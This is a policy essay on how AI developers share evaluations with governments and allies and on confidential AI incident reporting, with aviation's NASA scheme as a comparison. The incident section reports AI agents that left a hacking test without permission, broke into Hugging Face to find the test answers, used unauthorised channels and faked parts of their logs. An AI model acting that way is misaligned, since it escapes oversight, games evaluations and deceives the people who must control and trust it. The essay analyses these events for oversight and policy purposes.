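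Nobody outside the companies can yet check the figures either. A developer that wants to impress investors has a motive to exaggerate its lead, and a rival that believes the exaggeration may cut corners to catch up, as the Americans did with missiles. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify such numbers, which would help with this problem.

If the companies had exchanged the same figures confidentially through the Forum, the figures would have reached the readers most likely to react by hurrying, but not governments or the public. Calder faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. It can give Wexley the method of its cyberattack test, so that Wexley can run its own, and share the score only with the government.

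## Sharing capability evaluations with governments and between allies

Calder's government will probably want more than Calder's own score, because a developer can choose easy tests or report only some results. Government testers therefore ask to use the model. Calder can give them an account and keep the weights on its own servers, so they can send tasks and receive answers without holding a copy of the model. If Calder comes to distrust the testers, it can close the account, but it can't take back a report or the answers they already have.

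### What a government tester receives

How much the testers learn depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Calder's model might answer only 9% of the government's 200 test questions correctly with safeguards on, because it refuses most of them, and 62% with safeguards off. The lower score shows roughly what an ordinary customer could get from the model. Hospitals need to prepare for attackers with a working jailbreak or stolen weights, and the higher score shows what those attackers could get.

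The Next Web reports that developers frequently give CAISI, the American testing centre, models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can test for biological weapons assistance, automated cyberattacks and agents that would be hard to control. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public.

| What Calder provides | What the government gains | What Calder risks | Can Calder withdraw it? |
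|---|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluation report | Detailed results at once, from tests Calder chose | Leaks about its next product, or use by regulators | No |
| An account on the finished model | An independent check of what customers can do | An unflattering result | Yes, apart from answers already given |
| An account on a version without safeguards | A measure of what a thief or jailbreaker could do | An intruder who takes over the account and uses the model for an attack | Yes, apart from answers already given |
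| Notice before training begins | Months of extra time to prepare | Disclosure of its plans to competitors | No |

### What the agreements say in public

The American centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, says the two memorandums are not legally binding.

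NIST did not release the memorandums, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). An outsider could therefore learn what the government would test, but not who else in the government could read the results, what they could use them for, or whether the developer could object to sending them abroad. The institute said it would work closely with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback, which implies that it would share some information with that counterpart.

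On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that the agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as research, and let developers supply models with reduced or no safeguards. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The Next Web reports that the companies can withdraw at any time and that the centre cannot block a release.

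The renegotiation shifted the purpose of the 2024 agreements from safety research towards national security in less than two years. The companies agreed to the change, as purpose limitation requires, but a company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

UK AISI's access is voluntary too. Leading developers have let it test models before release since soon after the British government founded it in 2023. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine the developers that give it models.

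Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release to measure whether they can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered the framework on 2 June.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued several agencies for information about it, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

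The test questions have to stay secret, but there seems to be much less reason to hide the rules about who may use the results. If those rules are strict, publishing them would reassure developers and allies and make a breach more embarrassing.

### The September request

By July 2026, the White House was taking a larger part in deciding who could use new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cites two people who said the administration was choosing which companies and other organizations could have the latest ones. OpenAI had already restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy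 "ad-hoc" in August.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the policy existed "because they're American companies" and that it applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026) gives the fullest account in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

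Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

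The administration's stated reason was to make sure that American systems were safe before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The concern was plausible because the first Mythos model, which Anthropic announced in April, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

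On 11 October, less than three weeks after the policy became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says that it restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump and the two companies named in the request did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1, and whether the White House abandoned the policy or only made an exception for Britain.

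### A veto over a private company's model

The White House was acting as if it were the originator of models built by private companies. The American official based the claim to that role on the companies' nationality.

Joint control in the postwar UKUSA alliance is a partial precedent, but each side in that alliance had agreed to give the other a veto. The published descriptions of the testing agreements mention no such veto over what a developer shares with an ally.

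A developer's nationality is also an awkward basis for deciding who controls testing of its models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If each government could decide who tests its own developers' models, Britain and the United States would both have a claim to Google DeepMind's models, and each could block the other from testing them.

Governments can restrict private exports by law, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the United States blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company can usually challenge a legal order in court, but an informal request gives it nothing to challenge, even if refusing would be unwise. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while most other accounts describe a request. The difference may be small for a developer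 that depends on federal goodwill.

The security argument reasonably supports delaying a general release, since the government can repair its systems before thousands of strangers have the model. It is a weaker reason to delay giving the model to a close ally's testing institute. British testers would look for many of the same flaws, and British hospitals run the same software. A second team also reduces the chance that everyone misses a dangerous capability. If each team had an independent 60% chance of noticing it, at least one would notice it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The real gain would be smaller, because testers tend to use similar methods and overlook similar things.

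The United States may also have needed the British tests more than it admitted. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The pause lasted at least 17 days. For a developer like Calder, ten weeks from release, that would be about a quarter of the time the ally had to test the model and ask for changes. The ally could still test it after release, but by then customers, and perhaps attackers, would be using it.

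None of these accounts reports any misuse by UK AISI, so the pause, like the American one on intelligence for Ukraine, also weakened the recipient's reason to behave well. In the repeated game, if an unrelated decision has a one-in-ten chance of permanently ending the relationship in each period, the discount factor *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.81. With a 50% chance of detection, the largest temptation the recipient will resist then falls from 45 to about 21. A short pause also weakens the recipient's incentive, but by less.

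Calder could give its home government the first look without letting it delay an ally indefinitely. Their agreement could give the government ten days to name a specific risk, such as an unrepaired flaw in a federal system, before Calder opens an account for the allied institute. If the government names one, Calder would wait until an agreed date. ODNI sets similar deadlines for requests to pass on ORCON documents.

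### A testing centre under new management

A developer that shares findings with CAISSI also has to consider how the centre may change over the next year or two, since it changed several times in 2026.

| Month in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. The White House removed a new director after four days. |
| May | The centre announced that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. |
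| June | The press reported that the administration had told it to stop publishing reports on leading models. |
| October | The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. |
| November | The press reported that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre still had no permanent head. |

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for its account of the June instruction. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirms that publication stopped and says that Congress began asking why in August. The account of the informal reporting line also comes from unnamed sources, two former officials who know about the discussions.

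The Information reported the plan to move officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, both of whom the Commerce Secretary had invited to help run the centre. Cairncross's office also made the September request and refused to release the framework documents. A developer that thought the testing centre was separate from the officials who decide which outsiders may have a model would now find Cairncross involved in both.

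Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the closer connection to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. All of this could be true. Findings would reach decision-makers faster from the White House, which a developer might welcome if it wants the government to act on a warning.

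None of these changes broke a publicly known use restriction. But they show that restricting a finding to "the testing centre" gives little protection when the centre's management can change without the developer's consent. Calder would do better to name the people or posts that may read its report, and to require the centre to ask permission again if any of them moves or starts answering to someone else.

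The halt to publication also makes it harder for allies to get results. UK AISI, like anyone else, could read a public report and pass it on without asking. Once the centre keeps the same results to itself, an ally has to request them and probably needs the consent of both the US government and the developer. Some developers will be relieved that their models' weaknesses aren't published. OpenAI, however, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

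### How long a promise has to last

The centre can't credibly promise that nobody will ever use Calder's findings for a new purpose, but it may be able to promise this for as long as Calder needs.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the centre's purposes change in a way Calder would object to. An evaluation report is most sensitive for about six months, until open-weight models catch up and Calder's competitors have seen the finished product. The chance of a change in that time is about 11% (1 − √0.8). Calder's near-miss log could be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor for at least three years, over which the chance is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). These numbers are illustrative, and the estimate might need to be higher for a centre that has gone through the events of 2026. But they suggest that a developer can share evaluations under a memorandum, and should want the use restrictions written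 into law before it hands over incident logs.

A deletion date would help with both. If the centre has to erase Calder's report after six months, a later director can't find a new use for the file.

Congress may openly change the centre's purpose. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals from December 2026 that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would leave more details open and, like MONITOR, rely on independent organisations for testing.

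If one of these passes, developers will want to know what happens to findings they shared when testing was voluntary. A regulator that inherited CAISSI's files would have years of results that companies supplied for other purposes. Congress could bar the regulator from using those results, and the regulator would lose little because it would have the power to run its own tests. However, a file might show that a model already on sale is dangerous. An exception for continuing dangers would let the regulator use that file while the rest stayed closed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves time to decide how to handle the old files.

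UK AISI's purposes could also shift. According to Butcher, Narayan was preparing to warn that developers can't be left to regulate themselves, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards. An American developer might wonder whether its test results will support rules its own government opposes.

### Whether governments accept a supplier's conditions

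The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government can react when a supplier restricts what its product can be used for. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which The Next Web describes as a blacklisting. As part of the same dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

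The retaliation was severe, but the National Security Agency used Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. CAISI continued to test Anthropic's models and renegotiated its agreement with the company. The government as a whole neither accepted nor rejected Anthropic's conditions, and agencies that badly wanted the technology found ways to get it.

The dispute over military use still affected who would run the testing centre, the civilian body that receives unreleased models from all the major developers. In April the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

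This is weaker evidence about safety findings than it may seem, because Anthropic's conditions restricted things the Pentagon wanted to be free to do. A rule that an evaluation report may be used only to warn hospitals and improve safeguards rarely prevents a military operation, so a government gives up little by accepting it. The same conflict would arise if the finding had military value. A report on how Calder's model breaks into industrial equipment could interest an agency whose job is to break into other countries' equipment, and accepting Calder's restriction would then mean giving up something the agency wants. Calder should expect its conditions to hold least often for such findings, and should leave the working details out of the report.

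### Sharing between national institutes

The American and British institutes have cooperated more smoothly than the events of September suggest. Their governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 that provided for joint testing and staff exchanges. Later that year the institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports on both. Originator control was hardly an issue, because each institute had its own arrangement with the developers and neither had to get the model from the other.

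That approach works only for institutes that developers already trust. In November 2024 the two institutes joined counterparts from seven other countries and the European Union in an international network. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on subjects such as general knowledge and performance in several languages. Because neither the model nor the subjects were secret, the members could compare their methods without asking anyone's permission, but the exercise did not test whether they could keep shared information confidential.

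Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose that safety institutes receive warnings from developers and exchange them with each other through the channels governments already use for classified information. They reason that a dangerous capability developed in one country can cause harm in all the others. Using existing channels would save years of negotiation, and those channels already provide originator control and purpose limitation. But they would also bring the usual delays of classified sharing and exclude any institute whose staff lack security clearances. Some members of the network also have no intelligence agreement with the United States.

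Sending sensitive findings to the whole network would be risky even if every member were fairly reliable. If each of nine recipients had a 2% chance of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). The members can reduce this by sharing different things with different partners:

- Test methods could go to every member, with the dangerous questions removed.
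- A one-page warning about a new capability could go to every member whose country needs to prepare.
- Scores and detailed results could go only to institutes that the developer has approved.
- Each institute would negotiate access to the model with the developer, as the American and British ones did.

The second item is the most valuable. The members could agree on it fairly easily, since a warning without technical details reveals little about the product. Such a warning would help countries that will never get early access to a model but whose hospitals will face the same attacks. The network could also use the EU AI Act's route for exchanging confidential information with foreign authorities, if testing institutes qualify for it.

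An ally also has to offer something in return. UK AISI's money and experienced testers give developers and the American centre a reason to want it involved, which may have helped Narayan's lobbying. A small institute could specialise. Singapore's, for example, tests for content that would be harmful in Singapore, which an American team would be badly placed to do.

### Telling governments before and during training

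By the time Calder tests a finished model, hospitals have ten weeks until its release and perhaps another six months until attackers can download a similar model. Belfield and others want developers to tell governments earlier.

Belfield's list of possible disclosures before training includes the model's expected capability, the computing power, the expected dates and a description of the training data. It also includes how close the model would come to any risk threshold, the choice of testers, and the time and resources for testing. Other items are the location, ownership and energy source of the computers and the security measures around them.

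These items carry different risks. The expected capability is useful to a government that has to warn others, and a competitor would learn little from it that it had not already guessed. The dates and computing power mainly help competitors and investors. The location of the computers and the details of their security would help a thief most. A government needs to know that the security is adequate, but it could check this by sending an inspector instead of keeping a description on file.

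Before training a model, developers can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it will be able to take over a company's network.

Pistillo and Stix suggest a way to deal with this during development. They sort precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model acquires on the way to a dangerous capability, into zones by how close they are to that capability. A developer would tell the government as soon as its own tests find a precursory capability. As the model moves into later zones, the institute would protect the information more strictly, classifying it if necessary.

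For cyberattacks, a model in the early zone might be able to write an exploit for a known flaw. In the middle zone, it could combine several exploits to get into a simulated network, and in the last, it could carry out a complete attack without human help. If Calder's model reached the middle zone three months before the final tests, and Calder reported it then, defenders would have about eleven months instead of about eight before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

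The earlier warning is also more likely to be wrong, because some models will pass the middle zone and never reach the last. A hospital that has prepared for two attacks that didn't come may ignore the third warning. To avoid this, the testing centre could share early reports with only a few software makers, and warn hospitals only when a model is close to the last zone.

Early disclosure also gives the home government more time to control who else learns about the model. It can do little to keep a model from allies if it first hears about it at release, but with six months' notice it can ask the developer to keep allies out of testing altogether, much as the White House did in September. Developers and allies should therefore agree on the terms of onward sharing before they decide how early the reports begin. Calder could offer its government notice of each new zone on condition that the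 allied institute gets the same one-page notice within ten days, unless the government names a specific risk.

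## Reporting AI incidents in confidence

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking skill, had left the test environment without permission, and were looking for the test's answers.

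A developer can plan how to share an evaluation months ahead, but it has only days to plan how to share information about an incident. At first, it may understand very little of what happened.

### Six weeks of disclosures

The public learned the facts in stages, first from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a statement OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and updated twice.

| Date | Who spoke | What became public | What remained unknown |
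|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events | Which model it was, who ran it, and whether it had affected customers' data |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, during an internal test with reduced safeguards | When OpenAI had first seen signs of trouble |
| 27–30 July | Both | A detailed timeline, and the agents' use of four accounts on four other services | The same |
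| 26 August | OpenAI, and two outside research groups | OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour in late May | Why that observation did not lead to a stronger response |

OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), changed the understanding of the incident most. About six weeks before the break-in, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. The company connected the two events the next day and had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

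The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated on terms agreed with OpenAI. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. California's attorney general has announced an investigation that may go further. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* raises the broader question of how often this has happened at companies that kept quiet, which nobody in government can answer.

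### The test for a "critical safety incident"

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Only California's law was in force at the time of the breach. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. New York's law takes effect the same day. California gives developers 15 days to file an ordinary report, while New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

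Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. The fourth category requires no harm, but an incident has to meet several conditions to qualify.

| Condition | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons to doubt it |
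|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around their restrictions and, METR later found, faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means of solving the task |
| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking on set tasks, not attacks on a real company | It was an evaluation, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose |
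| The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world | It caused limited financial damage and no injuries |

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguable and the third was the hardest to satisfy. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Both judgements came before the reports of 26 August, which strengthened the evidence on deception and included OpenAI's own warning about loss of control. The case for reporting is therefore stronger than it looked then, but the breach may still not meet the third condition.

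The law's wording excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena object that, under the law, a developer has to work out whether its model deceived it, and how much the event raises the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report. The report is supposed to help answer those questions. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

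OpenAI also proposed on 21 August extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's legislature was then in the last days of its session, and it is unclear whether lawmakers took up the request.

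That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not what OpenAI's staff saw in May, which mainly concerned OpenAI's own systems. Yet a report of what they saw in May would have been the most useful. If California's 15-day deadline had run from then, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in.

### Where a state report can go

According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a California incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later.

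The public can't obtain the report through a records request. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer can't veto this. The list doesn't include other states or foreign governments, so UK AISI would probably have to get a California report from the US federal government or the developer.

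The reporting section of California's law does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 restricts how regulators can use shared information, while California's law mainly restricts who can read the report. That makes sense for a law meant to hold companies to account, but it also gives companies a reason to report no more than they have to.

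California has stricter rules for the summaries that large developers must also send the state, which describe how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the clause on passing reports to other governments doesn't mention them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws, such as Illinois's, that restrict the sharing of such assessments, because the assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. Strict limits may encourage developers to write more candidly, but letting the federal government read the summaries under the same limits probably wouldn't reduce that candour much.

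From 2027, California must also produce an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first summary may contain very little.

### The European duty

When *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports to national regulators about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it since August 2026.

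The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the European scheme much better than the Californian one.

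It is less clear whether the European reporting duty applies to a model that no customer could use. The model that led the attack was for internal research only, but OpenAI reported the breach anyway, and its report prompted the AI Office's investigation.

### How pilots report their mistakes

The 2025 survey also compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that a single reporting system seldom achieves both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering information to an agency that may fine them. A country that wants both may need separate systems. The best-known system built for learning is the American one for pilots.

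In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines were never told.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Few pilots used it, because they would have been confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It works as follows:

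1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an event on a form. The person's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. If so, it forwards the report to the responsible authorities with the name attached.
3. Analysts read the other reports and may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing. It removes names from the report and deletes or generalises dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
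5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards. It publishes de-identified reports in a database and draws lessons from them in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

A pilot who files a report gets two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation forbids the agency from using the report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA still proves the violation from radar records, an FAA policy waives the fine or licence suspension, though the violation stays on record. The waiver applies only if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently and filed within ten days. It doesn't cover accidents, crimes, a lack of competence, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

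In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he entered restricted airspace he had been told to avoid. The mistake had no consequences, but the same confusion could kill people another time.

NASA has received roughly two million reports since the 1970s, according to Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, or about 40,000 a year. TinyFish, an AI company, says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. Many pilots presumably file mainly to get the waiver, but that doesn't make their reports less useful. The total shows that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

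Aviation also collects reports from several sources. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The nine-industry survey cites a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were recorded in the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. An equivalent AI system would take reports from victims as well as developers. In July, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the owners of the four other accounts each had a different part of the evidence.

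### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed an AI version of the pilots' system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). NVIDIA had launched the alliance, an industry coalition, the week before. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft, and names NASA's system as a model.

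Members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses, and preserve the prompts, logs and permissions involved. Under the draft quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer whose agent mistook a real company for part of a test would still have to report it.

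| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

OpenAI was not a member of SAFE, but it notified Hugging Face and the public well within these time limits, counting from 20 July. SAFE would have made more difference in May, if its rule on near misses covered what OpenAI's staff had seen.

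The draft says no vendor should control the exchange. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance itself would analyse the reports, and its members include competitors, customers and suppliers of the reporting companies. NASA has no such interests. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers", which would keep regulators from running the system, but developers will want to know whether observers may read the reports.

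SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a member had preserved. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share, but this may apply only to the companies that joined.

The companies whose agents had caused the best-known incidents did not join the alliance. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among its nearly 40 initial members. Membership had passed 120 by the time of the SAFE proposal, but Cybersecurity Dive found that OpenAI and Anthropic still had not joined. Some model developers are members, including Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite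 in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists as a partner.

The three absent companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body also collects incident reports, the lessons will be split between two groups. With its current membership, SAFE could have received Hugging Face's account of the July breach but not OpenAI's.

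THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, which manages many open-source projects, to have a neutral home. After the move, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, not a working exchange.

### Whether immunity would work for companies

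Accascina thinks the comparison with aviation is sound, because AI developers also need somewhere to admit failures without each report leading to a lawsuit. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that controllers and radar operators can see what an aircraft does even if nobody reports it, whereas the public knew nothing about the AI incidents until the companies involved chose to disclose them. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer immunity after a summer of such disclosures.

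Flores's point about visibility is also relevant to how much immunity is worth to a company. Suppose Calder would face a $1 million fine if someone discovered its unreported near miss, and lawsuits and lost customers would cost it another $20 million if the story became public by any route. Outsiders have a 5% chance of finding out on their own. A promise to waive the fine if Calder reports is worth 5% of $1 million, or $50,000.

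Reporting also creates a new way for the story to get out. If the chance of that is 2%, and the story would come out anyway in 5% of cases, the expected cost is 0.02 × 0.95 × $20 million, or $380,000. Calder would lose by reporting, even if the regulator gave it full immunity.

A pilot is in almost the opposite position. The waiver is worth a lot to a pilot because radar may well have recorded the mistake and a suspended licence can cost months of income. A leak would do little harm, since few people would sue over a brief wrong turn.

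A legislature could give Calder more reason to report by raising the penalty for silence. Because Calder has only a 5% chance of paying it, the penalty would have to be at least $7.6 million to outweigh $380,000. If outside auditors raised the chance of discovery to 25%, $1.2 million would be enough. Immunity and inspection therefore work better together than alone. Protecting the report from use in lawsuits would also help, because it would reduce the damage from a leak.

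These figures are invented, and they leave out any wish to help others or be known for honesty. OpenAI admitted its part in the July breach without a promise of immunity. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating, so the chance of discovery was far above 5%.

Immunity could also shield a company that deserves punishment, but aviation's exclusions suggest a reasonable compromise. A law could waive fines for prompt reports of inadvertent near misses, but not for repeated failures or incidents that harm outsiders, and it could leave victims' claims unaffected. Such a rule would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably cover the observation in May. This seems right, because a report in May could have prevented harm, while one in late July could mainly explain harm that had already occurred.

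Another option is to take reports from engineers instead of companies, as NASA does from pilots. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the May activity might have described it to an outside body if one had existed. Engineers have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so the scheme would have to protect them against dismissal and claims that they broke a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious risks. But an engineer usually can't bring the logs, and a company could often guess which member of a small team had made the report.

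Either version needs an intermediary like NASA. CAISI has the expertise and isn't a regulator, but after its reorganisations in 2026 few developers would trust it to keep their reports from the rest of the government. They would be more likely to trust a body whose founding law forbids it to hand over raw reports than one that only promises not to.

### Confidential reports, public lessons

Accascina proposes "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default for SAFE. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

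The case for making lessons public is strong, because no membership list covers everyone who builds AI systems. The makers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are outside the Frontier Model Forum but could read a public bulletin, as could a hospital that runs agents on its own computers.

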